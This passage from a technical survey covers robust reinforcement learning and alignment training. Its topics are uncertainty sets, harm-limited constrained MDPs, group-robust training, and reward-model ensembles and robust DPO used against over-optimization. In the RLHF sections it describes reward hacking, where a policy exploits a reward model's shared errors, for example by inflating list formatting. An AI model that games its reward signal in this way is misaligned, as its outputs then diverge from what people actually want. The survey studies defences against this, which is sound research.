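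Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, treat this feature of chi-squared and KL sets as an advantage. Their agent has no simulator and learns only by acting in one training environment. Under a total variation set, its performance may depend on states that it almost never visits in training, a problem that earlier work handled with added assumptions about failure states. Chi-squared and KL sets avoid this problem, and Ghosh and colleagues prove guarantees for both without such assumptions. But a designer worried about unprecedented disasters needs to account for the states that training never reaches.

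The amount of data required for their KL guarantee also includes a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps, this factor is more than 10⁸⁶. Their lower bound does not include it, so the true requirement may be far smaller.

At the other extreme, a KL set can be so large that probabilities stop mattering. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the best-estimate model. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that once the radius reaches log(1/p), the agent has to plan for the worst path that the best-estimate model allows. With p = 0.001, that radius is about 6.9, which is large enough for the set to include a model in which a one-in-a-thousand outcome is certain. The data requirement becomes SA/p, roughly enough for the learner to see every possible outcome at least once. It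 doesn't depend on the desired accuracy ε, because the learner needs to know only which outcomes are possible.

The savings under total variation also depend on giving every state and action the same radius. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* allows the radii to differ, up to a maximum of σ, and judges policies by their long-run average reward. When the required accuracy is high, the number of samples is at least proportional to

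SA(H + σH²)/ε²,

where H now limits how much the starting state can affect the agent's total reward in the worst case. The σH² term is the additional cost of robustness. With H = 100 and σ = 0.1, it makes the bound 11 times as large. The choice between the two routes is a problem of this kind, because the designer doubts one and is certain of the other.

Adding a harm limit doesn't necessarily increase the amount of data needed to learn a robust policy. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves bounds on the data needed with such a limit that match the bounds for robust learning without one.

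### Measured returns for simulated robots

The theory above assumes that a planner can list all the states in a table. For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, neural networks have to approximate the value of each state, and researchers have to measure the price of robustness by experiment.

Satheesh and colleagues trained four simulated robots with three standard learning algorithms: PPO, SAC and DDPG. They compared ordinary training, robust training with a fixed KL radius of 1, and a curriculum that starts with a small radius and enlarges it as the agent copes. They trained each agent for a million steps and tested it under random actions, sensor noise and altered physics, with five training runs per setting. The table gives average returns for two of the robots when the physics parameters varied by up to 10 or 50 percent:

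| Robot and algorithm | Change in physics | Ordinary | Fixed radius | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO | 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 10% | 4,130 | 4,001 | 5,212 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 50% | 849 | 805 | 1,662 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |

Under mild changes, the fixed radius reduced Walker2d's return by 71 percent with PPO but only 3 percent with SAC. It also did not reliably help when conditions got worse. Across all twelve combinations of robot and algorithm, it beat ordinary training in five under the 10 percent changes and in six under the 50 percent changes, once by less than a point. An agent that does badly in both mild and harsh conditions probably failed to train properly, rather than trading performance for safety. Satheesh and colleagues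 report that using a large radius from the start can leave the learning curve flat.

The curriculum did much better, with returns averaging 24.1 percent above the next-best method across all tests. It also often earned more than the ordinary agent during training, which Satheesh and colleagues attribute to better exploration. This was possible only because the ordinary agent had evidently not found the best policy for its training environment after a million steps.

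The curriculum may also have trained agents to be less robust than the fixed radius did. In Satheesh and colleagues' analysis, the radius settles below its target of 1 by an amount proportional to γ/(1 − γ) times the average price of robustness at each step. Agents with the highest price of robustness therefore train with the smallest uncertainty sets, which could explain some of the curriculum's advantage.

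It is also unclear what the radius measures in these experiments, because the simulator's physics are deterministic: a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A KL set around a deterministic prediction contains only that prediction, so solving the robust problem exactly would give the same result as ordinary training at any radius. The differences in the table therefore probably come from the neural networks' approximations, and they are weak evidence of how much performance a robot loses when it is protected against a specified range of physical changes.

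## Reinforcement learning with a harm limit that must hold under model error

Satheesh and colleagues' robots had a single score to maximize. A designer who also cares about harm could subtract it from the score, but would have to decide in advance how much reward a unit of harm is worth. A *constrained MDP* avoids that decision by keeping a separate total for harm. The agent maximizes expected reward while keeping expected harm within a budget. (Papers in this field usually call the harm "cost".)

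Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The risky one gives a reward of 1 and causes harm 2 percent of the time. The safe one gives a reward of 0.4 and never causes harm. If the limit on harm is 1 percent, the agent can take the risky action half the time, for an average reward of 0.70. Without the limit the average would be 1, so the limit lowers the average reward by 0.30.

The *Lagrange multiplier* of the budget is the reward gained per extra unit of permitted harm. Raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 percent lets the agent take the risky action 55 percent of the time, which adds 0.03 to its reward. The multiplier is therefore 0.30 per percentage point.

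The multiplier also acts as a penalty per percentage point of harm. If the penalty is 0.30, the risky action is worth 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, the same as the safe one. The agent would always take the risky action if the penalty were lower, and never take it if the penalty were higher. *Primal-dual* methods search for the right penalty during training. They raise it when the policy exceeds the harm limit and lower it when harm is below the limit, while they keep improving the policy's reward minus the total penalty.

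### The added cost of model error

Now suppose the risky action's harm rate could be up to u percentage points above the estimate. If the limit must hold at every rate from 2 to 2 + u percent, the agent can take the risky action at most 1/(2 + u) of the time, which gives a reward of 0.4 + 0.6/(2 + u).

| Possible error u | Risky share | Reward | Loss from the limit alone | Added loss from model error | Multiplier |
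|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The added loss rises quickly as u grows and then levels off. However large u becomes, the reward never falls below the safe action's 0.40, so model error can lower it from 0.70 by at most 0.30. The loss doesn't jump as it did in the four-model example because this agent can mix its actions in any proportion.

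The multiplier predicts how fast the loss starts to rise. At u = 0 the agent takes the risky action half the time, so each point of possible error adds half a point to its worst-case harm. With a multiplier of 0.30 per point of harm, removing that half point should produce a loss of 0.15. The loss from the first full point of error is only 0.10 because the multiplier falls as the possible error grows. When each risky action might do more harm, each point of permitted harm allows fewer of them.

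Model error reduces the reward here only because there is a limit on harm. Without one, the agent would take the risky action every time, whatever the value of u. If the best estimate is right, an agent that allowed for u = 2 does harm only 0.5 percent of the time, half of what the limit allows.

### Learning the set from data

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build their uncertainty sets from samples. They try each action in each state many times in a simulator, count how often each next state follows, and put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each frequency. This standard interval contains the true probability with at least the chosen confidence, whatever the sample size. For the risky action, if harm occurs in exactly 2 percent of trials, the 95 percent intervals give:

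| Trials | Highest plausible harm rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.66 |

A hundred times as much data reduces the added loss from 0.21 to 0.04.

So far the designer has known that the safe action is harmless. If the agent had to learn this too, 100 harmless trials would still leave a plausible harm rate of up to 3.6 percent. The upper limits for both actions would then exceed the budget, and no policy would be allowed. The agent would need about 370 harmless trials to bring the safe action's upper limit below 1 percent.

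No number of trials can show that a harmful outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. The second assumption excludes disasters rarer than that minimum.

They used the sets to build a *shield*, a filter that allows an agent only the choices that keep the probability of breaking a safety rule below a limit in every model in the set. They tested it on a media-streaming task, a gridworld and a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. As the number of samples increased and the sets shrank, the agents' returns rose towards those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. With too few samples in a slippery version of Pacman, the sets were so large that no shield could meet the limit.

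### Why the right price may not exist

In an ordinary constrained MDP, the penalty per unit of harm found by a primal-dual method leads to the highest expected reward within the harm limit, provided that some policy keeps expected harm strictly below that limit. This property, *strong duality*, holds because an agent can mix any two policies. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them, its expected reward and harm are each halfway between those of the two policies. The best achievable combinations of reward and harm therefore form a concave curve, and for every point on the curve there is a penalty at which no other policy achieves a higher value of reward minus the penalty times harm.

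Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, showed that strong duality can fail when a limit must hold under every model. Their counterexample has two states, which could represent a machine that is either working or in maintenance. The agent earns 1 per step while the machine works and nothing during maintenance, but it must guarantee a minimum amount of maintenance, which plays the same role as a limit on harm. Each attempt to start maintenance fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and maintenance lasts one step. The discount factor is 0.5.

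Under any single model, discounted working time and discounted maintenance time add up to 2, so the trade-off is a straight line. The robust problem combines two models, because reward is lowest when attempts usually succeed and maintenance is lowest when they usually fail. The two worst-case totals therefore no longer add up to 2, and the curve bends inwards. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that the worst model for reward may not be the worst model for harm.

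Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a maintenance floor of 1, which no policy can meet, since even attempting maintenance at every opportunity guarantees only 0.22. With a feasible floor of 0.11, their formulas still give a small gap. The best policy that depends only on the current state attempts maintenance 47 percent of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.70, while the value computed from the best Lagrange multiplier is 1.73. For any multiplier, the agent does best by either always or never attempting maintenance, so a primal-dual method can keep switching between too much maintenance and none.

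An agent can meet the floor and guarantee the full 1.73 by tossing a coin once and then, depending on the result, either always or never attempting maintenance. The gap in this example therefore comes from considering only policies without memory. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* likewise reports that such policies can be suboptimal under robust limits. But the coin toss meets the floor only on average, and the machine gets no maintenance in half the runs.

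Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, assume that for each model there is a policy that meets the limits with room to spare, and they state that this implies a zero duality gap. The maintenance example satisfies their assumption and still has a gap, so the assumption doesn't guarantee a zero gap for the robust problem in general. Their primal-dual method nevertheless did significantly better than the baselines when they tested it on models from the uncertainty set. A primal-dual method may still reach the best policy despite a gap, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, but the designer loses the guarantee that it will.

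The gap can be much larger when the limit applies to the peak harm in a run instead of the total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 8, does harm of 0.5 and can be repeated forever. The other gives a reward of 4, does no harm and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 0.4 on expected peak harm, the best memoryless policy achieves a value of 25.7, while the value computed with the best penalty weight on harm is 64.8, even though there is no model error. Choosing one action at the start, with an 80 percent chance of the harmful one, and sticking to it would again achieve the higher value. Under either policy, harm reaches 0.5 in 80 percent of runs, so a policy can meet a limit on expected peak harm even when most of its runs exceed that limit.

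### Training without a price

Ma and colleagues propose a method that alternates between reducing harm and increasing reward, without using a penalty weight to combine them. If the policy breaks a limit, the next update reduces the violation. Otherwise the update tries to increase the reward, and the method keeps a record of the best acceptable policy so far. Their theorem bounds both the lost reward and the remaining violation by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with training and one proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. More training can't remove the second term, and the guarantee on harm gets weaker as the designer's uncertainty grows.

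Ganguly and colleagues instead give the agent one objective, the larger of two numbers: the amount by which it breaks the limit, and its shortfall in reward divided by a large constant. Any sizeable violation outweighs the reward term. They prove that the resulting policy meets the limit if the designer knows a margin by which the optimal policy meets it. They compared this method (RNPG) with a variant that uses a different update rule (RPPG) and an earlier method (EPIRC-PGS). Each cell gives reward, then harm:

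| Task and harm limit | RNPG | RPPG | EPIRC-PGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swim, 42.5 | 102.1 / 42.2 | 120.3 / 43.1 | 121.2 / 48.1 |
| Frozen lake, 52.5 | 109.2 / 39.2 | 61.4 / 53.1 | 60.3 / 57.7 |
| Garbage collection, 52.5 | 172.2 / 22.1 | 161.2 / 49.2 | 142.5 / 55.6 |

In the last two tasks, RNPG earned more reward and did less harm than the other methods. In the river task, only RNPG met the limit, but it earned 15 percent less reward than RPPG, which exceeded the limit by only 0.6. An agent could have avoided some of that loss by using RPPG's policy in a third of its runs and RNPG's in the rest, which would have averaged a harm of 42.5 and a reward of about 108. All three methods train for the worst case, so the table doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses by allowing for model error.

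### What a limit costs, and a ratio that can mislead

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, measured the loss from having a limit at all. Their agent, SafeQIL, is not told what counts as harm and has to infer it from 40 human demonstrations. They compared it with an ordinary SAC agent that ignores harm, on four simulated tasks with three training runs each. They summarize the trade-off by a ratio, the percentage fall in harm divided by the percentage fall in reward. The table gives reward, then harm:

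| Task | Ordinary SAC | SafeQIL | Ratio | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 0.38 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 1.71 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 0.64 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 0.54 | 7.5 / 0 |

In PointCircle2, harm fell by 92.5 percent and reward by 54.0 percent, which gives 1.71. A higher ratio means that the agent gave up less reward for each percent of harm avoided. (A multiplier runs the other way, from harm to reward, and measures a small change at the limit instead of the whole move from no limit.)

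The ratio doesn't measure whether the remaining harm is acceptable. In CarPush2, one rival method had a ratio of 1.16, about twice SafeQIL's, but did more than three times as much harm. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. SafeQIL lost only 2.1 points in that task, but this is a 141 percent fall because the SAC agent earned just 1.5.

In the two-action example, the ratio also doesn't measure the extra reward an agent gives up to allow for model error. An agent that goes from always taking the risky action to taking it half the time cuts harm by 50 percent and reward by 30 percent, which gives a ratio of 1.67. An agent that allows for u = 8 cuts harm by 90 percent and reward by 54 percent, which also gives 1.67. Papadopoulos and Vouros also report a "robust" ratio, which makes each result worse by one standard deviation. This penalizes methods whose results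 vary between training runs, but it doesn't test them under different models.

The human results suggest that much of SafeQIL's loss of reward was unnecessary for safety. In CarPush2, the human did no harm and earned five times as much reward as the SAC agent. In CarButton1, the human earned 28 percent less than the SAC agent, while SafeQIL's reward fell by 120 percent.

### Results with and without robust training

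To separate the reward lost to a harm limit from the further reward lost by guarding against model error, an experimenter would need to test three agents under the same best-estimate model: one without a limit, one that meets the limit under that model, and one that meets it under every model in the set. None of these studies reports all three.

Ma and colleagues came close to measuring how much a limit lowers the score in tests with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot scored highest after robust training without an energy limit, but it exceeded that limit. Their method scored higher than a robust primal-dual method when both were trained with the limit.

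Two other tasks kept the limit and compared robust with non-robust training. In a gridworld, the agent had to avoid obstacles and edges and lost 0.1 reward per step. Both agents trained in an environment where every move succeeded, but in the test environment they slipped at random. The non-robust agent took the shortest path, which risks breaking the limit when the ground is slippery. The robust agent took a longer, safer path and lost 0.1 for each extra step, whether or not the ground was slippery. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get up a hill without exceeding a speed limit, both agents reached the goal under normal gravity. With gravity 20 percent stronger, the robust agent broke the speed limit much less than the non-robust one.

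Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that robust training sometimes also led to higher reward when the dynamics changed. They trained their robust agent under randomly varying gravity and the other agents under normal gravity, then tested all of them under varying gravity. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the standard deviation of gravity was 0.5 in the robust agent's training and 2.0 in the test. The robust agent performed best, with a peak harm of zero. In HalfCheetah, where harm meant using too much torque, the standard deviation was 2.0 in training and 1.5 in the test. The robust agent stayed under the harm limit and earned the highest return, although two of the three other agents had earned higher returns during training.

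The comparison favors the robust agent, because only that agent trained under varying gravity. Its training also explicitly allowed for the worst case, and the results can't separate the effects of the two. A fairer baseline would train under the same varying gravity without the worst-case allowance. CartPole is the more demanding test, because gravity varied four times as much as in training, while in HalfCheetah it varied less than in training.

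The primal-dual agent is a particularly weak baseline in CartPole. It earned less reward and exceeded the peak limit even under normal gravity, so its failure in the test is little evidence about robustness. A better comparison is the agent trained under normal gravity with the same objective as the robust one. That agent also stayed under the harm limit in the test.

The robust agent's lower HalfCheetah return during training doesn't measure the price of robustness either. That agent trained under varying gravity while the others trained under normal gravity, so the difference reflects both its caution and a harder environment.

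Safety and reward are also unusually compatible in CartPole. Dropping the pole early ends the run, which stops the reward and counts as a harm of 10, so an agent that balances well under unfamiliar gravity improves both scores. But in the two-action example, a higher harm rate doesn't change the reward for the risky action, so the robust agent gets less reward than the non-robust one even when the best estimate is wrong. Its only advantage is that it stays within the harm limit. If the risky action's true harm rate is 4 percent, the agent that ignored model error does harm 2 percent of the time, twice what the designer allowed.

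## Training neural networks for the worst group or the worst reward model

The robot experiments varied gravity, which a designer can write down as a number with a range. Designers of systems that classify photographs or answer questions rarely have such a number, but they can often divide their data into groups and ask for good performance in each. The uncertainty set then contains every mixture of the groups, because nobody knows how common each group will be in use. As in a credal set, the mixtures don't change the worst case, so only the group with the highest loss matters. The training problem is

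min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. Researchers call this *group distributionally robust optimization*.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied worst-group training to three datasets that each contain a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour, very few men are blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. A network that relies on the clue does well on average but badly on groups for which the clue is wrong, such as waterbirds pictured on land.

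Their algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the network, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight. Gradual changes in the weights matter because an earlier method that switched entirely to the worst group was sometimes unstable. The algorithm adds less than 5 percent to computing time.

### Why robust training first made no difference

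With standard settings, the method helped little. On CelebA, ordinary and robust training both reached 41.1 percent accuracy in the worst group. Large networks can memorize their training data, which leaves almost no loss in any group and so nothing for the worst-group objective to improve. Their errors appear only on new data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the same explanation for why the method needs strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

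Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty on large parameters a thousandfold for CelebA, and the two methods came apart. Ordinary training sacrificed the rare group, whose accuracy fell to 37.8 percent. Robust training reached 86.7 percent. Stopping the training early had a similar effect. With regularization tuned separately for each method, the accuracies on new data were:

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average, ordinary | Average, robust | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, robust |
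|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Robust training lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raises accuracy in the worst group by 11 to 41 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the rare group will be. Blond men make up 0.85 percent of the CelebA training data. If they are the worst group for both networks, their gain adds about 0.35 points to the average, so accuracy on everyone else must have fallen by about 2.4 points. The robust network would then have the higher average accuracy if blond men made up more than about 5.5 percent of the photographs.

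A simpler remedy is to give every group equal weight, whatever its size. On CelebA, this lowered average accuracy as much as robust training did but raised worst-group accuracy only to 83.3 percent. On MultiNLI, it lowered average accuracy to 81.2 percent and left worst-group accuracy slightly below that of ordinary training. There may be no fixed weights that work better. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1. Penalty weights on harm can fail for the same reason when the set of achievable trade-offs is not convex.

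### Groups in current language models

The networks in those experiments are small and old. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the idea to train Qwen3 language models on mathematics, at sizes of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They grouped problems by how often the model solved them and regrouped them as it improved. One version of the method gives more weight to groups with high losses. Another keeps the average number of attempts per problem fixed but moves attempts from solved problems to hard ones.

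The metric was the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight tries. Compared with standard training, which treats all problems alike, reweighting raised this share by a relative 9.7, 13.1 and 9.0 percent for the three model sizes, and moving attempts raised it by a relative 10.6, 10.6 and 9.2 percent. Average performance therefore went up. Standard training had put effort into problems the model could already solve, and a model can improve at hard algebra without getting worse at easy algebra.

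A trade-off is more likely when groups want different things. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzes votes from LMArena, where people compare answers from two language models. For the five pairs of models that divide users most, the preference reverses between groups 42 to 47 percent of the time, typically between English and non-English prompts. The paper's method trains no models and instead uses a random mixture of existing ones to serve everyone. As the uncertainty set grows, the mixture wins more often in the worst-served group and modestly less often in the best-served ones.

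### Several reward models in place of one

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a neural network, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. To discourage large changes, they subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original.

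The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, so the optimizer's curse applies. Its score usually keeps rising during training, while the quality people would see rises for a time and then often falls. This is called *over-optimization*, a form of reward hacking.

One defence is to train several reward models R₁, …, R_k and distrust answers on which they disagree. For a prompt x and an answer y, the two main formulas are

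minimum = minᵢ Rᵢ(x, y)

penalized mean = mean of the Rᵢ(x, y) − λ · variance of the Rᵢ(x, y),

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. They can favor different answers, as in this invented example with λ = 0.2:

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Mean | Penalized mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | **6** | 2.4 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | **4.5** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4** |

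The plain mean selects A, the penalized mean B and the minimum C. If the mean is the true quality, choosing B loses 1 point and choosing C loses 2. If the third reward model is right, A is worthless and C is the best of the three. The penalized mean selects B instead of A once λ passes about 0.07, and C once λ passes about 0.38.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

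robust reward = −β log( average of exp(−Rᵢ/β) ).

An imaginary adversary shifts weight towards the reward models with the lowest scores, with a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The result approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the penalized mean with λ = 1/(2β).

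The penalized mean can be too pessimistic when scores are lopsided. With λ = 0.5, answer A gets −3, which is lower than any of its scores from the three reward models. The exact formula with β = 1 gives 1.1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalized mean as a default, because you can't learn much about the shape of the distribution from a handful of reward models. With five reward models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent.

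The minimum is also more cautious than it looks, because the adversary can choose a different reward model for every answer. Suppose one reward model gives a policy's answers 10 on one prompt and 0 on another, and a second reward model does the opposite. The policy averages 5 under either model, but the minimum is 0 on both prompts. A rectangular uncertainty set in a Markov decision process is too pessimistic for the same reason.

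### The first ensemble experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They used it to label pairs of answers, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people, and trained five much smaller reward models on the result, varying only the random seed.

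In one set of tests, the researchers generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. When the labels were noisy, scoring answers by the ensemble's plain mean led to over-optimization, but using the minimum or the penalized mean did not. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, using an ensemble raised final quality, as measured by the large reward model, by about 75 percent with noisy labels and about 30 percent with clean ones.

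In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest with no notable loss of quality. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of quality. Pessimism about rewards therefore preserved quality here by reducing the need for the KL penalty, a cruder form of caution that holds the policy back even where the reward model is right.

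Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less encouraging. They trained reward models on real human preferences and built some ensembles from networks with separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. These ensembles were more diverse, and worked better, than those whose members shared their pretraining. With the largest of these reward models, they picked the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 assistant replies. A bigger reward model preferred the chosen text to one from the original policy at these rates:

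| Rule | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Minimum of five | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Mean of five | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, but pessimism lowered the win rate compared with simple averaging. Using the minimum lowered it by 1.7 points for summaries and 2.4 for replies. A pessimistic rule did slightly better than averaging only with smaller reward models on the summary task, for example by 73.1 to 72.1 percent with the smallest.

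An ensemble could still fail under strong optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants with their smallest reward models, then lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The bigger reward model's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for assistants trained on a single reward model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for those trained on the mean of five. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did not help, and the score fell from 1.70 to 0.64.

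This happened because the reward models shared errors. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training on an ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists. On one task, summaries doubled in length. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. If all five reward models overrate lists by the same amount, the variance is zero and the minimum is as inflated as the mean. Adding more measurements of the same kind doesn't cancel a shared error, as with the faulty scale in the knapsack problem.

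This also limits ensembles designed to use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three small output layers to one shared network and gets about the same quality as three separate reward models. But output layers that share a network probably share most of its mistakes.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from, so a designer can penalize unfamiliar answers instead of answers on which reward models disagree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network's prediction error is higher for unfamiliar kinds of answer, so they subtracted that error from the reward.

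They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, by choosing among up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The table shows accuracy as they moved weight from the reward model's score to the penalty:

| Weight on the penalty | Best accuracy at any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
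| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Accuracy rose with caution up to a weight of 0.8. Raising the weight from 0.8 to 1 lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with 512 answers, because at a weight of 1 the reward model has no effect on which answer is chosen. The most typical answer is right nearly 80 percent of the time, which also suggests that this reward model was a weak guide.

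The reward model was less reliable on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. With 512 answers to choose from, selecting by reward alone gave 1.7 percent accuracy, combining the reward with the penalty gave 11.0 percent, and using the penalty alone gave 22.1 percent, although the predictor was trained only on GSM8K answers. These results are good evidence that caution can help when the reward model fails badly, but they don't measure how much caution reduces performance when the reward model is good.

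*Pessimistic reward fine-tuning* makes the reward model itself cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the developer alternates between finding answers that the reward model scores highly and retraining that model to be more pessimistic. In principle, the policy can then maximize the reward without a KL penalty.

### Doubting the preference data

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For each pair, it computes a margin M, which measures how much more the trained model favors the preferred answer than the original model does. The loss is −log σ(M), where σ(M) = 1/(1 + e^(−M)) is the implied probability that people prefer that answer. This loss always falls as M grows, so training pushes σ(M) towards 1 even if the label is wrong.

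Now let an adversary reverse a fraction ρ of the labels. Reversing a label adds exactly M to the loss, so for positive M the worst-case loss is

−log σ(M) + ρM,

which is smallest when σ(M) = 1 − ρ. A designer who allows for 10 percent of labels to be wrong gets a model that aims for 90 percent confidence, with M at about 2.2. At 25 percent, M falls to 1.1. *TPO* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a method that also allows for shifts in the prompts and in the mix of groups. The price is a weaker response to labels that were correct.

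Robust training seems to sacrifice little performance when doubt is moderate. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which applies the idea to rankings of several answers, reports that robust training largely preserves performance when the labels are clean and improves it when they are noisy. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on one reward model's preferences and tested them on different objectives. Their robust versions of DPO did better than ordinary DPO in these tests. However, the proven bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons.

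*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such conservatism can reduce average usefulness, and that labels can be systematically wrong.

### Doubt about wishes and doubt about the world

These methods cover only part of the uncertainty that a safe policy would have to handle. Hahami and colleagues note that when a language model writes text, the transitions are deterministic, since adding a word to a sentence has a known result. Only the reward is uncertain. But if a patient asks an assistant whether two drugs are safe together, five reward models can agree on which answer people prefer and all reflect the same false belief about the drugs. Predicting what happens to the patient requires a world model, and the ensemble contains only one view of that outcome.

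The sets are also much smaller than a set of plausible world models would be. Sagawa and colleagues used four or six groups in their main experiments, with examples of each in the training data. A disaster that has never happened has no examples to form a group, so its loss can't influence training. The modest drops in performance measured for groups and rewards are therefore closer to what a policy would give up to guard against known weaknesses than to what it would give up to be safe in every plausible world.

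A study of harm would need to measure usefulness and safety separately. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, show that learning under harm limits can be written as a worst-case problem in which an adversary chooses how heavily to penalize harm. They tested their algorithm by fine-tuning a 70-million-parameter language model to be helpful within a safety limit. They tracked whether the combined objective converged, so their results don't show how much helpfulness was lost.

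None of these studies measures both average capability and worst-case safety on a recent language model. A direct test would be to train one model on the mean of several harm scores and an otherwise identical model on the worst of them, then compare the two on ordinary tasks and on the kind of request each handles most dangerously.

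## A pessimistic Bayesian agent that can defer to a mentor

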